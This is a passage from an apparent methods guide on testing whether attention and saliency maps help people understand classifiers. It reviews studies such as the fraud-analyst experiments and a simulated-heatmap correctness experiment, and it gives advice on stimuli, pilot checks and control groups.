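| Error rate: from a convenient 50% to the actual rate | Little affected if all groups have the same rate | Higher for performance on errors, because there are fewer of them | Covers users with realistic expectations of the classifier |
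| Incentives: from a flat fee to professional consequences | Little affected if all groups have the same incentives | Lower if users take more care, higher if their goals conflict | Covers the effort that users really put into reading the map |
| Time: from no limit to a deadline | Harder, because reading the map takes time from other things | Higher, because users save time in different ways | Covers users who may skip the map |
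| Other information: from none to the journal, authors and classifier's confidence | Harder, because users may find the same information elsewhere | Higher, because users rely on different items | Covers what the map adds to this interface |

Researchers can make these choices separately. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how people understand decision trees and linear models, used real but simple subject matter, such as mushrooms, so that lay participants could follow it. Its discussion of ecological validity leaves specialised fields such as healthcare to future work.

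The classifier's error rate affects how many mistakes are available for analysis, and therefore the sample size. It also affects participants' behavior, because people learn how often a classifier is wrong and adjust how closely they check it. A medical researcher who expects one wrong label in ten might glance at the map only when a label surprises her. If half the labels in the experiment are wrong, she has reason to study every map, and the experiment will overstate how much people look at the maps in practice.

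Few studies test explanations with the intended users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of the papers it reviewed (0.70%) had tested their claims on people, and many of these had recruited college students. Even a realistic study that uses one hospital's screening software may not generalise to another hospital's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating the results of a single study as information about one specific configuration of model, task and users.

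### The fraud-detection experiments

The most direct evidence that the setting can change the answer comes from two experiments on credit card fraud. Both used feature attributions on tabular data rather than attention maps or other heatmaps. Each explanation listed the six transaction details that contributed most to a risk score, with red for those that raised it and green for those that lowered it. An online retailer was already using the model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), to approve low-risk transactions and decline high-risk ones automatically. Human analysts reviewed most of the cases in between.

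Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three professional analysts review 1,300 past transactions. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for tree-based models. This was already more realistic than most studies, but half the transactions were fraudulent, far more than in reality, and the researchers counted all correct decisions equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made these changes:

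| Design choice | 2021 experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent transactions | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual rate |
| Measure of correct decisions | Accuracy and related error rates | Percent dollar regret |
| Analyst's options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Control conditions | Data only, data and score | The same, plus explanations with random or irrelevant details |
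| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | The same questions in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

Percent dollar regret (PDR) is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the weights that the researchers set after analysing the data and consulting the analysts, the calculation is:

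PDR = 100 × (0.8 × value of legitimate transactions declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate transactions)

The 4 stands for the sale plus expected future sales worth three times as much. The researchers assumed that a wrongly declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, so a wrongful decline costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the transaction's value. A missed fraud costs 3 times the transaction's value, or 3.75 times as much as a wrongful decline for the same amount.

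| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, follow-up | Seconds per decision, follow-up | PDR, follow-up (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
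| With random details | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The clearest reversal between the two experiments was in the effect of the score. Adding the score lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021 (p = 0.08, significant at the study's 10% threshold) and raised it by 5.6 points in the follow-up (p = 0.03). Adding explanations to the score appeared to raise accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points in 2021 but made almost no difference in the follow-up. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not significant when they compared the explanations with the score alone, which is the comparison that isolates what explanations add. The two experiments therefore conflict less about explanations than the follow-up's summary suggests,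 because the benefit that disappeared had not been established in 2021.

The fraud rate explains part of the change in accuracy. In 2021, analysts with only the data caught 35.9% of the frauds and correctly approved 84.3% of the legitimate transactions. At those rates, if 15% of the transactions had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been 0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3 = 77.0%, close to the follow-up's 76.6%. But the same calculation for analysts who also saw the score gives 72.1%, ten points below the follow-up's 82.2%. Either the analysts used the score differently in the follow-up, or the 2021 result was partly chance. We can't tell which differences mattered, because the follow-up changed many things at once and the analysts had already worked with the score by then.

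Accuracy was a poor measure at the realistic fraud rate because approving every transaction would be right 85% of the time, more than the analysts managed in any condition. But if frauds and legitimate purchases had the same average value, this strategy would have a PDR of about 13%, worse than every condition in the table. The score improved accuracy mostly by reducing the number of wrongly declined customers, the cheaper kind of mistake, so PDR fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. None of the explanations improved PDR significantly either.

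The explanations slowed the analysts down by about 16 seconds per decision with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. The version that Amarasinghe and colleagues published in 2024 found similar delays after adjusting for the analyst and the transaction's value. These times include a 10-minute penalty for each escalated transaction. The penalty matters most for the score, which cut escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of decisions. That drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved. Practice may also have affected the times, since the analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the slowest, and they may have learned to ignore explanations later on.

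The analysts made similar decisions when the explanations contained random or irrelevant details, so the content of the real explanations seems to have made little difference. They could still tell the explanations apart, and were significantly less confident when the details were random or irrelevant. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME.

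Even the follow-up differed from real work. One analyst found it much less stressful, because there were fewer transactions to review in the time available. Unlike at work, the analysts received no feedback on their mistakes. At least some of them also checked the details in the explanations, which they might not do on a normal day. This checking could account for some of the delay.

### Proxy tasks and actual decisions

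The fraud experiments changed the conditions around a single task, while *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) changed the task. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and information from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. In the proxy task, a form of forward simulation, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 different people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation on screen.

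The AI was right on 75% of the meals. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Neither was a heatmap. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for half of the meals.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred, in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
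| Accuracy in judging meals when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy in judging meals when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred, in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

A study with only the prediction task would have found that the two explanations worked equally well and that people preferred being shown similar meals. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, although it left them worse at overruling the AI's mistakes (p = 0.01). Their ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can accept its recommendation about a meal without that effort.

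The two tasks also differed in other ways. Participants earned $2 for the prediction task and $5 for the decision task, and only those in the prediction task were told the fat content. The prediction task also had no group without explanations, so it could not show whether either kind helped. In the decision task, accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations added. The test of the gain from adding explanations (p = 0.02) appears to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave 24, so the evidence for that gain is weaker than the p-value suggests. The comparison of the two kinds of explanation does not have this problem, and repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

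Eleven people also thought aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made participants study them more closely, so thinking aloud, a common method for observing users, can make a realistic task less realistic.

### Task difficulty and heatmaps

Task difficulty can also affect how people respond to a heatmap. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) compared an easy task, judging from a picture of a body whether the person was obese, with a harder one, judging from a face whether the person was drowsy. The heatmaps it called "AI attention" were saliency maps made by applying Grad-CAM to convolutional networks, and did not use attention weights.

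The researchers used two networks to make two sets of heatmaps for each task. They trained one network on images without backgrounds, so that it would focus on the person, and the other on images with backgrounds, which drew it to irrelevant details. For the faces, they also trained the better network on a large collection of face images. In a first experiment, 129 people rated how well they could interpret the heatmaps, from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 50 highest-rated from one network and the 50 lowest-rated from the other. People were more accurate than the AI in every condition.

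In the second experiment, 209 people judged 50 images each and rated their trust in the AI after every ten. Some saw the AI's answer and could accept or reject it. For this group, showing heatmaps in the drowsiness task had a negative effect on trust, while heatmaps that were easier to interpret had a positive effect. Neither effect appeared in the obesity task. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people paid little attention to the heatmaps when the task was easy because they could judge the AI's reliability themselves. Other participants decided whether to hand the question to the AI before seeing its answer. Their results are harder to interpret because the paper attributes some effects on trust to the obesity task in one place and to the drowsiness task in another.

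In the statistical model, the negative effect applies to a heatmap with an interpretability score of 0, which is below the bottom of the scale, so it does not mean that an ordinary heatmap lowered trust. The net effect of a real heatmap is this negative effect plus the positive effect of its score, and the paper does not report the total. The model also treated each person's five sets of ratings as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The tasks differed in images and networks as well as difficulty.

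Trust also differs from understanding. Participants who trusted the AI less may have understood it better, since it was less accurate than they were. One attempt at realism may also have distorted the results. The researchers told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, and later suspected that some people who trusted it had answered more questions themselves to teach it.

In *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), the same researchers used a classic visual search task to study trust and a practical visual identification task to study performance. Because the task and the measure both changed, comparing the results cannot isolate the effect of the task.

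### What carries over from an artificial task

Researchers who favour minimal stimuli can argue that if a map does not help people who have plenty of time and nothing else to look at, it won't help busy ones. This is reasonable when the minimal setting makes the map easier to read. The argument fails when participants can answer correctly without the map, because then no map could improve their scores. This may have been the case in the obesity task.

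The argument also depends on both settings requiring the same ability, and Buçinca and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. Their two kinds of explanation did equally well in the prediction task but differed by 15 points when people had to notice the AI's mistakes. This is only a partial counterexample because it compares two kinds of explanation with each other, not with no explanation. Still, it shows that finding no difference in an artificial task is weak evidence about a task that requires a different skill.

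Some failures in artificial tasks resemble those in real ones. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a simplified version of matching papers to peer reviewers, in which participants had to find the best match for a text. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. In the fraud follow-up, confidence also rose without better decisions. However, nobody has reported testing the same highlights on real reviewer assignments, so it is not known whether this failure would occur there too.

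The argument against minimal stimuli is that an artificial task may remove the knowledge that makes a map useful. For example, a medical researcher who sees a publisher's name shaded may realise that the model classifying abstracts has learned something wrong. A volunteer looking at six made-up words can't notice such an error, because they don't know which words should matter. The experiment might then find that people learn nothing from the map, when its main use is to reveal mistakes that only an expert would recognise.

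The fraud analysts had this kind of knowledge. One said that how carefully they considered an explanation depended on whether explanations consistently matched their experience, and all three could tell sensible explanations from irrelevant ones. Yet their decisions did not improve. Expertise is therefore not enough to make an explanation useful, at least for judging individual transactions. The experiment did not measure what the analysts had learned about the model, so it does not show whether expertise helps people understand one.

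Researchers can often supply the missing knowledge and still keep the study controlled. For example, they could tell participants that one of the made-up words is only a printer's mark and should never affect the class, then test whether the map helps them notice that the network relies on it. All participants would have the same knowledge, and the researcher would know exactly what it was. If the map still doesn't help, lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation.

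### Matching the setting to the question

The right setting depends on what the researcher wants to be able to claim.

| Question | Setting |
|---|---|
| Can people learn how a model behaves from this kind of map? | Minimal stimuli and a model with a known rule |
| Does one property of the map, such as its correctness, affect what people learn? | Minimal stimuli, changing only that property |
| Do people understand this particular classifier better with the map? | Real inputs and the real classifier in a simplified interface |
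| Do the intended users do their work better with the map? | The working interface, with the actual error rate and a measure of success that matters in the job |

A team that only wants to know whether to keep an attention map in existing software can test it directly in the working interface, provided it has access to enough users and knows the right answers. Most teams will save money by starting with cheaper tests. Chen and Talwalkar propose four stages, from calculations without users to studies of real work. The sequence below follows theirs but splits the simplified user studies into two stages, because a map may help users with an artificial network but not with the real classifier.

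1. **Check the weights without users.** Compare the classifier with a version in which all attention weights are equal, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, and test the map's correctness. Stop if equal weights work just as well.
2. **Try simulated users.** Train a program to do the user's task from the information on screen, once with the map and once without it. Chen and Talwalkar report that this method agreed with the negative findings of the fraud study, but they warn that it does not imitate human decisions. Stop if the map adds nothing, unless its benefit should depend on expertise that the program lacks. If the program does better with the map, check for leakage before going on.
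3. **Test people with minimal stimuli.** Stop if the map does not help, provided that the study was large enough to detect a useful benefit, people without the map had room to improve, and participants had the knowledge they needed to interpret it. If any of these conditions is missing, correct the design and run the test again.
4. **Move to real inputs and the real classifier.** Keep the interface simple and recruit intended users if possible. If the benefit disappears, do not proceed to the working interface. Change one feature at a time, such as the texts or the classifier, to find out which one removed the benefit.
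5. **Test the map in the working interface.** Use the actual error rate and give users time to get used to the map, with feedback if they would normally receive it. Drop the map if it doesn't improve their work, or if the improvement is not worth the extra time. If it does help, test it again after any major change to the classifier, the interface or the people who use them.

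## Building a controlled experiment with minimal stimuli

Minimal stimuli let a researcher control what participants can know, but the researcher loses that control if the stimuli let participants reach the right answer another way. An eight-step procedure avoids this problem.

1. Fix a decision rule that you know completely. Otherwise you cannot tell whether a participant has found it.
2. Remove any cues that would let participants predict the output without the map, such as familiar words or one class being more common than the other.
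3. Vary one property of the map between groups, for example its correctness.
4. Hold the map's appearance constant. If the less correct maps are also paler or cover a smaller area, nobody can say which difference mattered.
5. Train participants with feedback. They predict the output for each item and then see what it was.
6. Test them on new items without feedback, so that the score reflects what they learned in training.
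7. Check before training that participants understand the task and the display.
8. Preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis before collecting any data. The researchers then can't adjust them to suit the results.

The last two steps happen before anyone sees a training item, but researchers can only complete them once they have settled the rest.

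### Random walks with a hidden peak

Baer and colleagues followed these steps closely in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment with 200 people recruited online. They tested whether people understand an AI better when the maps are more correct. The maps were simulated heatmaps in the style of feature attributions. They were not attention maps, and no real model or saliency method produced them.

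Each item was a curve of 200 points, the sum of a random walk and a single bump. The random walk took a small random step up or down at every point. The bump was 30 points wide and appeared at a random place along the curve. It was a peak of height 1 in Class A and a valley of depth 1 in Class B. Participants were to think of the class as an AI's decision.

The bump is hard to find by eye. With steps of 0.15, a random walk typically drifts by 0.15 × √30, or about 0.82, over 30 points. This is nearly the height of the bump, so the curve is full of random peaks and valleys. Prior knowledge doesn't help either, because the axes have no labels and the curves don't represent anything.

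The heatmap was a band of colour over the curve that marked the bump's position. To make it look like the output of a real method, the researchers altered 30% of its points at random and smoothed the result. For the less correct maps, they first moved the highlight left or right. For example, a shift of 9 points leaves 21 of the 30 highlighted points on the bump, an overlap of 70%, and puts the other 9 on a meaningless stretch of curve beside it. Four groups of about 50 people saw maps with an overlap of 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The highlight had the same width, colours and smoothness in every group.

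The highlight showed where the bump was but not which way it pointed. Since the researchers chose the position without regard to class, a highlight at the left end of the curve was as likely to mark a peak as a valley. To predict the class better than chance, participants had to look at the curve under the highlight, so the map could stay on screen during the test without giving away the answer.

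Before the experiment, participants had to pass a comprehension check. The researchers assigned people to groups only after excluding anyone who failed twice, so the check could not remove more people from one group than from another. In each of 20 training trials, participants predicted the class and then saw the AI's classification. They then did 20 test trials without feedback. Both phases had equal numbers of the two classes. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements about the explanations. Half of them finished within about 12 minutes.

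### What the participants learned

| Overlap of highlight and bump | Participants | Mean accuracy (chance = 0.5) | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern | Described only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 | 9 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in the map make little difference.

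The 51 participants who saw fully correct maps fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one near chance, so their mean score of 0.690 describes very few of them. Twenty-three of them got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. If the other 28 averaged 0.5, these 23 must have averaged about 0.92.

At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 0.75. Guessing on 20 two-way questions would give a standard deviation of about 0.11, close to the 0.13 in these groups, so most of these participants probably knew little or nothing about the rule. Less correct maps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

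More than half the participants failed to reach a high score even with fully correct maps, and it isn't clear why. Some may not have understood what the map was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They had all passed the comprehension check, but had apparently not realised that the colours showed where on the curve to look.

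The descriptions also did not always match the predictions. Two researchers coded each description as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys. With fully correct maps, 12 of the 23 accurate predictors named this pattern, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. People who could state the rule could usually apply it, as 12 of the 14 who named it were accurate predictors. At 85% overlap, 17 people named the pattern, but only eight of them got at least 16 items right. Some of the other nine may have known what to look for and been misled by the displaced highlight.

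Participants can predict well but fail to name the rule for at least two reasons. They may have learned to connect a shape under the highlight with a class without thinking of this as a rule, or they may have known the rule but found it hard to put into words. The coding of the descriptions was also imperfect, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the participant understood little. A study of this kind should therefore collect descriptions as well as predictions, but using the descriptions as its main measure would be risky.

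Self-ratings were even less informative. With fully correct maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where hardly anyone could predict its decisions, 40% and 37% still agreed. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but at most weakly with accuracy (0.24 or less when averaged over the groups). The correlation with accuracy was stronger only with fully correct maps (0.28 to 0.43), and within that group it was close to zero among people who got fewer than 16 items right. This last result is tentative because it comes from a small subgroup selected by its scores, but it is plausible that people who have misunderstood a system are also poor judges of whether they understand it.

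### What the experiment leaves open

Every group saw a map, so the experiment cannot show that even a fully correct map is better than none. It probably is in this task, because the bump is well hidden, but nobody measured what people can learn from the curves and feedback alone. Without that comparison, the low scores at 55% overlap could mean that the maps were useless or that they did harm by drawing attention away from the bump. If people without a map had scored 0.60, that would suggest the maps did harm.

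The threshold may also depend on how the researchers made the maps incorrect. At 55% overlap, the highlight covers little more than half the bump, which looks like a slope. A rising slope could be the start of a peak or the end of a valley, so a participant who looked only at the highlighted stretch had little evidence for either.

A different kind of error could have very different effects. If a map covers the bump perfectly on 70% of the items and misses it completely on the rest, the average overlap is again 70%. But someone who knows the rule would get all of the covered items right and about half of the others, for a score of 0.85. Real methods may make either kind of error, or produce scattered highlights that resemble neither. The percentages in this experiment therefore can't be compared with the correctness scores that researchers calculate for real maps, for instance by deleting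 words.

The simulated AI was never wrong, so a map that correctly showed what the AI relied on also showed what mattered for the task. With a real classifier, a map can be right about the AI but wrong about the task, as when a classifier of medical abstracts relies on the publisher's name. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the map's correctness separately, which would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when a map reveals it.

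### The same design with real attention weights

A researcher can adapt the design to test actual attention maps. Suppose they invent 240 five-letter words, half ending in a vowel and half in a consonant, and pick 40 as key words, 20 with each kind of ending. Each item is a row of six words, one of them a key word. The row belongs to Class A if the key word ends in a vowel and to Class B if it ends in a consonant. Every row has three words with each kind of ending, so participants can't classify it by counting endings. With 20 training items and 20 test items, each word appears exactly once, so participants can't memorise which ones are key words.

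The researcher then trains a small network on many other rows made from the same words. A single attention layer with one token per word is enough, and it leaves no earlier layers to mix information between words. If the network learns as intended, its largest attention weight falls on the key word. Like the highlight in the curves, the attention map then shows participants which word to look at, but they must learn from the feedback that the ending matters. The key word should appear equally often in each of the six positions for each class, so that its position gives no clue to the class.

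High accuracy does not prove that the network uses the rule, so the researcher needs to test that separately. Replacing the key word with one that has the other ending should change the network's label, while replacing any of the other five words with another non-key word should leave it the same. If the network passes this test on nearly every row, the researcher knows what drives its decisions and can check the attention map against that.

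Varying the correctness of a real attention map is harder. Moving the shading to another word, as Baer and colleagues moved their highlights, would turn it into a simulated map. The researcher could instead train a second network to give the same labels with different attention weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with recurrent networks. Both maps would then show real weights, and the researcher could check which one highlights the key word more often. If this fails, simulated maps are acceptable if the researcher reports them as simulated.

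### How people misread shading

Even a correct map can mislead people if they misread the values it shows. A participant might predict badly because she never worked out the rule, or because she thought the wrong word was the important one.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short reviews each, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so the ratings should have depended only on how strong the colour was.

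Colour strength had by far the largest effect, so people could broadly read the maps. But several irrelevant features also had an effect.

- Words seemed more important the longer they were, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the initial rise.
- Words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.
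- Words that expressed strong feelings received higher ratings than neutral ones with the same shading. Participants seem to have partly rated what would have mattered to them.
- The same shade received a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker.

The written comments supported the last two points. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. Another ranked the shades in a sentence and gave the third darkest a 3. Comparing shades in this way matters for attention maps because a designer can rescale each map so that its largest weight always gets the darkest colour. Nearly even weights may then look like a clear preference for one word.

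Two further studies tested whether these effects were general. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences, again with random shading, supposedly for a fact-checking model. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews with saliency maps based on integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but the other effects were less consistent. For example, a word's position in the sentence, capitalization, and grammatical role mattered only in the German study.

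Neighbouring words can also change how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure with 100 people and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. The shading was random for 64 of the people and came from SHAP values for a language model for the other 36. With random shading, a word in the middle range of colour seemed more important if it formed a phrase with a darker word to its left, as "York" does with "New". A dark neighbour that was unrelated to the word made it seem less important.

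With SHAP values, words in the same phrase affected each other in a different pattern, and the neighbour that mattered was the one on the right. So researchers can't correct for neighbours with a simple formula. It's safer to use stimuli without phrases, such as rows of made-up words. The study confirmed the earlier effects of word length and the order in which people saw the sentences, but sentence length had no significant effect when the shading was random.

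None of these maps showed attention weights, but shaded words look the same wherever the numbers come from, so people probably misread attention maps in the same ways. It is less certain how much this affects understanding, because the participants rated single words rather than predicting what a model would do, and a small bias in ratings might not change such predictions. Minimal stimuli make these biases easy to prevent. For example, using words of the same length removes any bias from word length.

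For real texts, Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours using a statistical model of how people had misread them reduced the drift in ratings over the session.

### Area, display and colour scale in images

Similar problems affect heatmaps over images. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM saliency maps matched an object in a photograph. Each person judged 60 photographs. For each photograph, they saw nine versions of the same map with different display settings, such as the level at which the colour began, and selected every version that captured the object well. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that marked each part of the image as either important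 or unimportant.

People were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object, and 2.41 when it covered only part of it. So one map can look better than another even when their errors are equally large. If a researcher testing correctness made some maps worse by enlarging the highlight and others by shrinking it, the maps would differ in the type of error as well as its size. Moving a highlight of fixed size avoids this.

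The type of display mattered more as the maps improved. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the area covered by either. For every increase of 0.1 in this measure, people accepted about 0.8 more heatmaps or contour displays, but only about 0.4 more masks. The gradations of colour evidently affected their judgement, perhaps by showing that they could ignore the fainter regions. In early trials, when people saw only one version at a time, their answers varied widely and depended heavily on the order. Participants were judging whether a map fitted an object, which is closer to plausibility than to understanding, but anyone who uses a heatmap to predict a model's output has to make this judgement first.

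The choice of colours is harder to assess. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people judged whether an image classifier was right, using saliency maps made by Grad-CAM, LIME or LRP (the method that AttnLRP adapts for transformers). Each person saw 16 images with maps in three colour scales, including Cividis, which is designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, although their average confidence was 73%.

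The paper concludes that the colour scale affects how people experience the task but not how well they do it. The evidence that it doesn't affect performance is weak. When people are close to guessing, a better colour scale has almost no chance of showing an advantage, because reading the map more clearly doesn't help if the map doesn't contain the answer. The paper's tests also compare people with and without visual impairments within each colour scale, rather than comparing the scales with each other.

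The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour blindness, were less confident than the others and found the task more effortful. The gap was no smaller with Cividis, and by the paper's measure of effect size it was larger than with an ordinary scale from blue through white to red. That ranking is doubtful because the paper gives the same group sizes for all three scales, but the p-values for Cividis are too high for such large effects unless the Cividis comparison included far fewer people. Even so, a palette's good reputation does not guarantee that participants can read it comfortably, so researchers have to test this.

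### Checks to run before the main study

Most of these problems would show up in a small pilot study. The checks below apply to both the curves and the made-up words.

| Question | How to check | What to do if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Do the stimuli or the maps reveal the class by themselves? | Train one simple program to predict the class from surface features, such as average height or the number of vowels, and another to predict it from the map's colours and positions alone | Rebalance the stimuli until both programs are close to chance |
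| Can people learn the rule without the map? | Give a few people the full training and test with no map | Hide the relevant part better, or there will be little room for the map to help |
| What is the highest possible score? | Have a program apply the rule to every test item | Remove ambiguous items, such as curves in which the random walk cancels out the bump |
| Can people use the map once they know the rule? | Tell a few people the rule and show them correct maps | Improve the display, because the difficulty is in reading it and not in learning the rule |
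| Do people look at what is under the highlight? | Show two different items with the highlight in the same place, and ask whether the AI must give both the same class | Explain in the instructions that the highlight marks where to look and is not the answer |
| Do people read the shading as intended? | Shade words at random, ask how important each one looks, and compare the answers by length, position and order | Use words of equal length in a fixed-width font, show the items in a different random order to each person, or replace the shading with bars |
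| Do the maps look alike in all groups? | Compare the highlighted area, the average colour and the sharpness of the edges | Make the maps again with these properties fixed |
| Can everyone tell the colours apart? | Ask people to match patches of colour to the legend, and record any visual impairment | Use a scale that differs mainly in lightness, or bars |

The fourth check would have been particularly useful in the experiment with the curves. If people who knew the rule had scored close to 1 with fully correct maps, the participants who scored near chance must have failed to discover the rule. If people who knew the rule had scored 0.75, the display or the stimuli would have been at least partly responsible for the low scores.

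Pilot participants should not take part in the main study, because they may already have learned the rule. The researcher should finish the pilot before preregistering, since the pilot results may lead to changes in the stimuli, the instructions or the exclusion rules.

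## Choosing what to compare the attention map with

Suppose people who see attention maps predict 66% of a classifier's labels correctly. We need a comparison group to tell whether the maps helped, and the choice of group determines what we can conclude. If people without maps score 60%, showing the maps helped. If people who see the same shading on the wrong words also score 66%, the maps may have helped only because the colour made people read more carefully. If people with LIME saliency maps also score 66%, attention maps do as well as LIME, but both could still be useless.

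The table lists eight comparisons, with the rival explanation that each can rule out.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No map | People would have done as well with the input, practice and feedback alone | Why the map helped |
| The model's confidence only | The map only told people how sure the model was | Whether the map's content or the mere presence of highlighting made the difference |
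| Random or displaced map | Any highlighting would have had the same effect | Whether the control map did harm |
| Deliberately altered map | People judge the model by its input and output, whatever the map shows | Whether people would be better off with no map |
| Map of human attention | The map helped by showing what matters for the task, not what the model used | Whether either map is better than none |
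| Another attribution method | Any method's map would have worked as well | Whether either map is better than none |
| Similar examples | Any extra information about the model would have worked as well | Whether the map and the examples would work better together |
| Ideal map that points to the answer | The task or the display was too difficult for any map to help | How close real maps come to the ideal |

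A group without maps should get everything else that the other groups get, including the same questions. In the first fraud experiment, analysts answered extra questions only when they had explanations, so the questions themselves could have changed their decisions. Every group should also see the model's confidence as a percentage. Otherwise, maps might help only because people learn to treat even shading as a sign that the model is unsure, which a percentage would show more simply.

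Random and displaced maps work like a placebo in a drug trial. In the fraud follow-up, analysts made similar decisions with real and random details. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from Chu and colleagues (2020), in which people classified images about equally well whether heatmaps marked relevant or irrelevant areas. A displaced map can also mislead people, as it may have done in Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, so a study that uses one should also include a group without maps.

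Comparing the attention map with an ideal, or "oracle", map is most useful when the attention map shows no benefit. In Im and colleagues' study, even the oracle maps brought no significant gain. An experiment that cannot detect an oracle map's benefit has little chance of detecting an ordinary map's.

### Confidence, heatmaps and similar photographs

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included several of these comparisons in one experiment, in which 320 people judged whether an image classifier's labels were right. About half saw pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. The classifier was a convolutional network without attention layers, so none of the maps showed attention weights.

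Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, while each of the others saw one of these additions:

- a Grad-CAM saliency map
- a saliency map from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the small areas that best support the label
- a heatmap from a separate network that finds the most prominent object in a picture and knows nothing about the classifier
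- the three training photographs with the same label that the classifier represented as most similar to the picture.

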